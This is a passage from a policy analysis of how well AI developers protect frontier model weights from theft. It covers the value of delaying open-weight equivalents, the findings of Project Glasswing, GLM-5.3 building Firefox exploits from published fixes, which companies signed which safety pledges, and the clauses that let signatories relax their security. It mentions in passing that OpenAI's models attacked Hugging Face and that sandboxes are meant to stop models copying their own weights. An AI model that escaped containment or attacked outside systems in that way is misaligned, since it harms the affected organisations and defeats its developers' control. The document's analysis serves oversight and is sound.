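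The table also assumes that the thief strikes on the first day. If attackers keep trying throughout the period, a late theft gains them little. Suppose better security lowers the chance of theft by *r* in each month. The average theft then happens halfway through, and the value becomes

$$V = \frac{r \times h \times m^2}{2}$$

With *r* at 2 percentage points and the same $1 billion a month, protection is worth $0.25 billion if the lag is five months, $0.04 billion if it is two and $0.81 billion if it is nine. Shortening the lag from five months to two now removes 84% of the value. This version strengthens the sceptics' case on released models, but it makes long internal use look even riskier.

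The harm per month, *h*, is far more uncertain than the lag. Published estimates of the lag run from about two months to ten, a factor of five, while guesses about harm could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. If the harm is $10 million a month, five months of protection are worth only $5 million under the first formula, which would not pay for much security. If it is $10 billion a month, even two months are worth $2 billion. When Lambert says an open Mythos would have been more or less fine and others predict disaster, they are disagreeing about *h*. Someone who says the lag is too short to matter is also assuming, often without saying so, that *h* is fairly small.

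### What the formula leaves out

Harm may be uneven over time, because a new hacking model could do most of its damage early, while the flaws it can find are still unrepaired. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief would do $2.5 billion of harm in the first month, $1.5 billion in the second and a total of $1 billion over the next three. The total is still $5 billion, but two months of protection would be worth $0.4 billion, twice as much as in the table. If attackers instead needed two months to organise, those two months of protection would be worth almost nothing.

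A rival state that steals the weights also gains from the lead itself, and that gain doesn't end when someone publishes an equally capable model. Toner says the case for adaptation applies only to policies about a fixed level of ability, not to policies about the frontier. The formula also applies only to a fixed level of ability, so theft by a rival state needs a separate estimate.

The developer also has to subtract the cost of its security. Some of that cost is shared across several models, since a secure building also protects later models. But the developer pays for the protection, while a theft would mostly harm outsiders. A company acting alone will therefore tend to spend less than the formula would justify, which is another reason for a shared promise.

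The formula also counts the months gained only as a delay. But if defenders repair software in that time, the capability does less harm once it becomes public, and that benefit can last for years. How much this adds depends on how well defenders use the time, and Project Glasswing is the best test of that so far.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in the first month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic later counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of only some of the partners. This total includes less serious flaws, so it is not comparable with the earlier one.

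Fixes are much harder to count. Anthropic publishes a list only for the open-source projects it scans itself. The security company VulnCheck has followed that list, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes the results as damning.

| Flaws counted | Date in 2026 | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical, in partners' software | 22 May | Over 10,000 | No total |
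| High or critical, reported to open-source projects | 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| All severities, in partners' software | April to July | At least 129,000 | No total |
| All severities, Anthropic's open-source list | 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| All severities, Anthropic's open-source list | 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained after the May update that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic gave three reasons for there being so few patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time had not passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason was much weaker by the autumn, when the list gained nearly 12,000 flaws but only 15 fixes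 in eight weeks.

The count of fixed flaws is probably too low, though. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed, and notes that Anthropic updates the list only in occasional batches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's figures and found only part of the criticism justified, because outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 fixes from the whole project, which can't be right because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

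The most useful finding is that companies can start repairs sooner than volunteers can. Anthropic's business customers, who can repair their own code as soon as they find a flaw, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, who first have to work out which reports are real. When independent firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 91% were genuine but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rated six others as low severity.

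Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 20 weeks after Glasswing began. That lag was long enough to patch any one flaw but far too short to clear the backlog. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. At the autumn's pace, another month of delay would have led to very few additional open-source repairs, so paying more people to make them might have helped more than a longer lag.

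VulnCheck knew of only two of the 442 flaws being used by attackers, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It may be partly right, but attackers use few published flaws anyway, and the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the dangerous ones first.

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders could have made many of the same repairs without exclusive access, and guarding the model gained them less. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was better. Mozilla found 271 flaws with it, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, although it may also have searched harder the second time.

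### Firefox and the danger of published fixes

Publishing a fix can show attackers where a flaw is before users have installed the fix. Ament and colleagues tested this danger on Firefox. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, GLM-5.3 built working exploits against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious web page.

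Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and a realistic test environment. A criminal would also have to pay for preparation, but probably only once. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome both get weekly updates, so an attacker this fast could have several days to use an exploit.

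Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Ament and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers overall. But Firefox had already received hundreds of fixes with the help of Mythos Preview, and that head start did not protect it from a model of similar ability in the autumn.

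Keeping source code secret may not solve the problem either. Ament and colleagues point out that Anthropic had shown Mythos working out flaws from Windows updates, even though Microsoft does not publish the code. They recommend keeping fixes private until users can install them, and delivering them faster. In the formula, these changes lower the harm per month, and they keep helping after the lag ends.

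### Why biology is different

Software defenders can run a dangerous model on their own code to find flaws, then replace the flawed code. Biological defences take much longer. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Once researchers have a candidate treatment, they still have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. The first Covid-19 vaccines, which set a record for speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. A lag of four to seven months, as AISI measured for hacking, would have ended well before that.

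A few months therefore allow much less preparation in biology than in software. They can still be worth a lot, because each month of delay postpones harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent. That harm may also be concentrated in rare, very large attacks. With invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack costing $1 trillion has the same average monthly cost as $1 billion a month from ordinary cybercrime. The formula gives both the same value, but a government could reasonably pay more to avoid the risk of the $1 trillion attack, since it might get no chance to learn from a smaller one beforehand.

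Toner suggests several measures for biology but warns that they are only a non-expert's sketch. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Most of this work doesn't require access to a frontier model. Early use of the best model helps organisations that hackers might target, but public health agencies mainly need early warning and money. Toner thought the buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun by 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

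Pilz and colleagues conclude that where attack has a large and lasting advantage, the spread of a model may be an unacceptable risk, and they want governments to develop ways of restricting it in advance. A floor for weights could support such a restriction but could not replace it, because a single open release would have the same effect as a leak. Some dangerous biological tools may also come from developers too small to be covered by any frontier pledge. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3.

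### Open models as a help to defenders

Supporters of open release dispute the assumption so far that the arrival of an equally capable open model is bad news. They argue that attackers will find some model to use anyway, while closed models often refuse to help the people trying to stop them. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 during the accidental attack by OpenAI's models because closed models had failed to help. When the writer's own team asked Claude Fable 5 to scan a program called OpenWorker for security flaws, its safeguards flagged the request, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests.

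Such refusals are hard to avoid, because a defender and an attacker looking for the same flaw may type the same request. Defenders who use an open-weight model also don't depend on a provider that could change or withdraw it. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Closed developers can reduce the problem by checking who their users are. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams models with fewer restrictions. In a test of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for a team with the basic defensive level of access, and none for a team approved for simulated attacks. For the team approved for simulated attacks, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. The programme can therefore give approved teams the model's full hacking ability, but a small organisation that has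 just discovered a break-in may not have approval.

Open-weight models help some defenders, but they do less to speed up the slowest part of defence, which is confirming a flaw, writing a fix and getting millions of people to install it. An attacker needs only one working exploit, which GLM-5.3 could build in a day or two. Open-source maintainers already have more reports of flaws than they can handle, so another free model that finds flaws won't relieve them unless it also produces reliable fixes. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws.

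The balance may shift towards defenders once developers routinely use such models to check code before publishing it, while attackers have not yet seen it. Anthropic expects software to become far safer eventually, but only after a dangerous period in which flaws are found faster than they are fixed. If Anthropic is right, extra time is most valuable during that period, and a delay could help even if open-weight models eventually favour defenders.

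The benefits of open release do not justify guarding closed models poorly, because defenders get none of those benefits when weights are stolen quietly. Someone who believes Anthropic should have published Mythos Preview's weights in April can still want them kept secure while they remain unpublished.

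## Counting the developers outside the pledge

A thief who cannot steal a signatory's weights may find a similar closed model at a company that has not signed the pledge. How much this weakens the security floor depends on which developers have not signed, how well they guard their weights and how good their models are.

### Listing who has the capability

A list of developers outside the pledge should start from a capability, because the pledge's membership list leaves those developers out. It should include every model that reaches a test score chosen to mark the level of concern, and record who developed the model, whether its weights are public and which pledges the developer has signed. Developers whose models nobody has tested should be listed as unknowns.

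Suppose the concern is hacking and the threshold is 160, the score of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index. OpenAI and Anthropic each have at least two closed models above that threshold. A complete list would also need scores for Google, Meta, xAI and the other large Chinese developers. The seven Chinese developers that Remler counted are Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai).

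The list also needs dates. Z.ai and Moonshot both offered models as a service before publishing the weights. Those weights were worth stealing until publication, after which the companies' security no longer mattered for those models.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments leading companies made that July. They promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. They also promised to store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", and to run a programme for detecting insider threats as strong as the one for their most valuable trade secrets.

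The text does not specify which attackers these measures should stop, so one company could comply at roughly SL2 and another at SL4. Tim Fist similarly warned in expert notes from CNAS (2023) that doing something on paper in security is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the main risks.

It is also unclear which models the promise covers. It applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise covers practically every serious model of 2026 if "current" means July 2023, but only models stronger than any yet released if the frontier moves over time.

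Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the pledge first. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, followed in September 2023. xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) extended the promise beyond American companies and their close allies. The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 included Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and Zhipu, which the UK government singled out in its press release as a Chinese member. MLex (2025) reported in February that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, were joining. The twenty companies do not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

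The Seoul text repeats the 2023 promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but leaves out the detail about access and storage. Its main commitments are to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the signatories cannot sufficiently reduce.

Zhipu had already signed the Seoul pledge when it published GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The release broke no promise about weights, because that promise covers only weights a company means to keep secret. Getting every developer to sign would therefore not have prevented it.

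Signing the pledge also hasn't guaranteed that a developer will publish a safety framework. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai published none for the earlier GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch.

### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the European Union's Code is voluntary but has a legal benefit. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to ensure cyber and physical security whether or not they sign the Code.

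The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers theft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must maintain strong digital and physical protections until they publish or retire a model, though the Code exempts models weaker than one anybody can download. Each signatory must also state which attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. That is close to RAND's SL3. No other pledge described here sets even a rough minimum like this.

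By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules, but it counts as a full member for the purpose of a security floor. Nvidia and every Chinese developer were missing from the list, as was Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

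### The American arrangements of 2026

The Trump administration made two separate arrangements with AI companies in 2026, and neither has a known requirement to protect weights.

The first is a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government and selected partners can get up to 30 days of early access. Several companies were already submitting models that month, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta to join them. The framework covers models above a certain level of hacking ability, but that level is secret.

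*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after a White House meeting on 4 August that the framework would exclude open models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) cites two people familiar with the meeting who confirmed this. The White House shared the details only with the companies present, and had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework covers theft.

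The exemption makes some sense for security against theft but much less for testing, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if the tests come too late.

The second arrangement is an accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a committee of the board receives the reports. These controls are meant to catch dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into other systems. Mascellino does not mention protecting the weights from theft.

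Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism either. But the six agreed to keep meeting to set standards, so they could still adopt a rule on weights. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the older pledges, did not sign this one.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest pledge, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has no clause on protecting weights. It commits developers to shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of known risks and, "where appropriate", independent testing. The passage most relevant to weight theft is about the value of sharing information on serious cyber incidents. On open-weight models, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open release.

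Published lists of the members differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch ministry lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

### Who signed what

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul | EU Code | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call |
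|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Has a clause on weights* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *None reported* | *No* |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
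| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |

Meta's absence from Paris makes no difference to weight security, despite the attention it got. Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code matters more, because the Code is the only one of the five promises that specifies which attackers to defend against. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have made none of the five.

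### What one weak outsider does to the odds

Suppose *n* signatories each have a chance *p* of losing their weights to a thief in a given year, and one closed outsider has a chance *q*. The chance of at least one theft is one minus the chance that everybody escapes:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n(1-q)$$

With five signatories and invented values for *p* and *q*, the results are:

| | Signatories at 5% each | Signatories at 1% each |
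|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| One outsider at 40% | 53.6% | 42.9% |

A floor that cuts the signatories' annual risk of losing a model from 5% to 1% removes most of the danger if the outsider is not counted. Once the outsider is included, at least one developer still loses a model in more than four years out of ten. A signatory that paid for the improvement might reasonably question whether it was worth the money.

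The floor achieved a reduction of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 17.7 points if there were no outsider. The first number is 60% of the second because the outsider has a 60% chance of escaping theft. In general, the outsider multiplies the floor's benefit by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the thief steals from the outsider. The signatories' security makes a difference only in years when the thief hasn't already got the capability from the outsider.

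If a developer outside the pledge publishes equally capable weights, *q* is 1 and the floor has no benefit for that capability, which is the sceptics' argument. A closed outsider with poor security reduces the benefit less, and more than half of it remains when *q* is 40%.

Bringing the outsider up to the signatories' original standard would help more than raising that standard. If all six developers had a 5% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 53.6% to 26.5%. That 27-point drop is about two and a half times what the five signatories achieve by tightening to 1% on their own. So when one developer is far weaker than the rest, the signatories may do better to work next on recruiting it, or simply helping it, than on their own defences.

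### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the thefts as independent, but several developers may use the same vulnerable software or the same supplier, and one flaw could expose them all. If the five signatories' models were always stolen together, the chance of losing at least one model would be 5% instead of 22.6%. Including the outsider would raise it to 43%. Cutting the signatories' shared risk to 1% would then lower the total by only 2.4 percentage points. However, a joint standard could require everyone to fix a shared weakness.

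The formula also treats one theft the same as five. That is reasonable if the concern is whether a capability escapes at all, but less so if five different thieves would each use their copy without sharing it.

The assumption that most overstates the floor's value is that *q* stays the same when the signatories improve, because attackers can choose their targets. A criminal group with time for one serious attempt a year might go for whichever developer looks easiest. While the outsider is available, that group would succeed 40% of the time whether its chance against the signatories was 5% or 1%, so the floor would do nothing to stop it.

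In a less extreme case, some attackers give up on the signatories and try the outsider, raising its risk from 40% to 50%. The floor then lowers the total chance of a theft only from 53.6% to 52.5%, so nearly all its benefit is gone. If the diverted attackers pushed the outsider's risk above about 51%, the floor would increase the total chance of a theft. Something like this already happened with distillation, when Zhipu's employees moved from Anthropic's newly protected model to easier ones.

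But attackers don't always know which developer is easiest to steal from, because developers rarely publish their weaknesses. And a state that wants a particular company's research model will not accept another company's product instead.

### When the outsider has a weaker model

All of this assumes that the outsider's model is as good as the signatories' models. When it is worse, as it often is, stealing it gains a thief less time.

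Take again the invented figure of $1 billion of extra harm a month, and suppose open-weight models catch up with the signatories' models after five months. A theft from a signatory on the first day would then cost $5 billion. If the outsider is three months behind the signatories, its model is only two months ahead of what anyone can download, and stealing it costs $2 billion. A thief with both models uses the better one, so only the larger harm counts. Keeping the same chances of theft, the expected harm per year is:

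| Outsider's model | Signatories at 5% | Signatories at 1% | Saved by the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the signatories' | $2,679 million | $2,147 million | $532 million |
| Three months behind | $1,750 million | $1,006 million | $744 million |
| No better than open-weight models | $1,131 million | $245 million | $886 million |

In the last row the outsider might as well not exist. However poor its security, a thief gets nothing there that isn't already free.

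Moonshot was nearly in this position in July 2026 for one ability, building complete exploits. It had launched Kimi K3 but not yet published the weights. K3 could not build complete exploits, so anyone hoping to steal a model that could had little reason to break into Moonshot. A few weeks later Z.ai was holding GLM-5.3, and the same thief would have had much more reason to target a Chinese developer outside the pledge. A list of which developers have the ability can therefore go out of date within a month.

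Some crimes don't need the best model, such as hacking a hospital that runs old software. For these, the outsider's model may work as well as the signatories' despite its lower test scores, and the first row of the table applies.

If Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that no developer outside the pledge can match, as the people who spoke to Axios believed, a thief could not get an equivalent model by stealing from an outsider with weaker security. That would change only if an outsider secretly had a similar model.

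### What is known about security at outside developers

The 40% in these examples is invented, and nobody outside DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba has the information to replace it with a real figure. None of the pledges requires these three to describe how they guard unreleased weights. The public evidence is mostly scattered incidents, which reveal something about the companies' general security habits but not about how they protect weights.

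In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It contained chat histories, secret keys and more than a million lines of logs. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. ByteDance, like DeepSeek, has signed none of the five pledges. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected, but an intern who can disrupt a training run may have more access than a good insider-threat programme would allow. Both cases are old by industry standards, and either company may have improved a lot since.

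Signatories have had their own failures. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND described happened before those companies signed their first pledge, so they don't show whether signing helps. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's failure was in containing its models rather than preventing theft, but it is a reason not to assume that every signatory is at 5%.

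Chinese developers face security rules at home. Remler describes a mandatory assessment that every AI product must pass before the public can use it, but sees the system as an instrument of political control. Passing it is therefore weak evidence of protection against theft. The same rules give the authorities access to training data and model weights. Beijing has no need to steal a Chinese model, so the chance of theft from a Chinese developer outside the pledge is irrelevant when Beijing is the attacker. If officials keep copies of the weights, a Russian agency or a criminal gang may have one more place to steal them from.

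Someone judging a pledge can still use a range for the outsider's yearly risk. If the outsider's model is as good as the signatories', the floor in the example lowers the chance of a theft by 16 percentage points when the outsider's risk is 10%, and by just under 4 points when it is 80%.

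## Reading the clauses that let signatories lower their protection

A careless developer that hasn't signed a pledge makes the shared floor less useful, even if every signatory keeps its promise. Some promises also let signatories do less once others publish weights or take fewer precautions. The EU Code drops its security requirements for a signatory's model if a downloadable model outperforms it. OpenAI and Anthropic have set their own conditions for relaxing precautions, though these affect weight security less directly.

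### The EU Code's exemption

Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree in Commitment 6 to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. For other models, the duty lasts until the weights are public or the developer has securely deleted them, so a retired model still needs protection if a copy remains on a backup disk.

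The exemption removes a lot of protection. Without it, signatories must be ready for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also keep a register of every stored copy of unreleased weights, encrypt the copies, limit who can reach them and check the backgrounds of staff who might. Models must run in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments meant to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. A stolen copy is less valuable when a better model is free to download, but the stolen model's developer still faces the same risk that the model will escape. Other parts of the Code still require signatories to manage the risk of losing control of a model.

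The exemption makes sense once a freely downloadable model is better at everything that matters to an attacker, but it is hard to tell when that has happened.

Anthropic, a signatory, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 might have become exempt on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the Progress Index. The earlier Kimi K3 had already beaten Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. By that measure, the duty would have ended in late July, about seven weeks after Fable 5's release.

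Neither date works for hacking, where Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models and even GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have something close to Mythos 5. Under one reading of the Code, Anthropic could therefore stop guarding the model while it was still far more useful for attacks than any model available for download.

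### What "inferior" leaves open

The Code defines neither "capabilities" nor "inferior". An appendix lists capabilities that can create risk, from hacking and weapons development to deception and the control of physical systems, but it gives no rule for combining them into one comparison. At least three readings are possible:

- **Overall ability.** A model is exempt if a downloadable model has a higher average score. Fable 5 would be exempt, on a date that depends on the choice of index.
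- **Every dangerous ability.** A model is exempt only if a single downloadable model matches or beats it at hacking, biology and each of the other listed dangers. Fable 5 would stay protected because of its hacking ability.
- **Any ability.** A model is exempt if a downloadable model beats it at one thing. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on Artificial Analysis's test of work in a computer terminal, so every closed model in that ranking would be exempt.

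The last reading would leave almost nothing to protect, so the drafters almost certainly didn't intend it. The second reading fits the rule's purpose best, but it can be too strict because an attacker can download one model for biology and another for hacking. Together, the two might make a closed model redundant even if neither beats it at both.

The Code also leaves unclear which version of a model counts. Under its glossary, comparisons in Commitment 6 refer to "a single model version", and versions can differ in their safeguards. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 as customers use it, with its hacking filters on, and find it inferior to an open-weight model that answers everything. But someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the filters with them, so a comparison meant to measure the danger of theft would have to use the version with the fewest safeguards.

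The drafters wrote a more careful comparison for another purpose, and Commitment 6 has none of its conditions. Signatories can skip some testing and publication for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on tests of general ability and of each specific risk. Signatories must also add a wide safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office. If the earlier model stops qualifying as safe, they have six months to find another model for comparison or apply the full rules.

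It has no separate duty to report an exemption either. Signatories describe their security measures in a report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market, and update that report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Exempt models will often be older ones to which the six-month rule no longer applies. The AI Office could therefore learn of a change late, and the public might not learn of it at all.

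The wording also doesn't require that the downloadable model be one its developer chose to publish. If a thief posted an excellent closed model online, a signatory could argue that every weaker model, at every company, was now exempt. That might be reasonable if the leaked copy stayed easy to find, but one security failure would then have lowered the requirement for everyone.

Small changes of wording can also reverse the rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, requires strong security for models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one" downloadable model. Read literally, this exempts only a model that is worse than every downloadable model, whereas the Code exempts a model if even one downloadable model is better. METR probably meant to restate the Code, but a company that copied the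 sentence would have promised much more than the Code requires.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement into two levels. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, through an existing route, and "Critical" if it could open a new route to such harm. OpenAI promises safeguards and security controls for each level but may adjust the safeguards if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

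OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. It also promises to share information showing that it is still more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that experts on AI safety and security disagreed about the revised framework, and that it allowed OpenAI to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

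The public acknowledgement is an advantage over the EU Code, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standards. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival publishes its weights, because almost any precaution would be more protective than publishing them.

The condition on overall risk is therefore the main limit on lowering protection. GLM-5.3 may well count as High for hacking, since it can build working browser exploits without help. If so, OpenAI could argue for lighter safeguards on a model of about the same strength. It could not argue the same for GPT-6 Astra, which is stronger, unless it also showed that the extra ability made no meaningful difference to attackers.

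It is unclear whether the clause covers theft. It refers to "safeguards", and OpenAI's lists of requirements usually separate safeguards against misuse from security controls. But elsewhere the framework explains "safeguards" as "safety and security controls". Either reading would let OpenAI relax a filter on customers' requests, but only the broader one would let it relax the protection of its weights. Outsiders would struggle to check the result in either case. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can work out a level of security from principles as general as OpenAI's.

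OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. If a rival's model is strong, the group could therefore accept safeguards it would otherwise reject, without any formal adjustment. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly might then never apply.

OpenAI may soon replace these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company thought its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI paused work on Astra. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* rated Astra the company's first Critical model for hacking and described stronger safeguards for its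 release. That announcement still linked to the 2025 framework. Anyone relying on OpenAI's promise will need to check whether the new text keeps the clause on rivals and clarifies what "safeguards" means.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic took a different approach when it rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier promises make sense only if other companies match them.

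Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include security controls for weights, regardless of what others do. It also plans to research defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. Security at roughly RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or automate AI research. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

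An appendix adds promises that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
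| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| At least one competitor is close and lacks strong measures | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row matters most for a security floor. One careless developer with a comparable model is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if all the others are careful. Anthropic would still keep its ASL-3 protections. A competitor's conduct can therefore stop Anthropic's security from rising to SL4, but this policy does not let it fall below the present level, which the EU exemption could do.

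In May 2025, for reasons unrelated to competitors, Anthropic revised its policy so that its present security level, ASL-3, no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the biological danger at that level came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats them than through theft.

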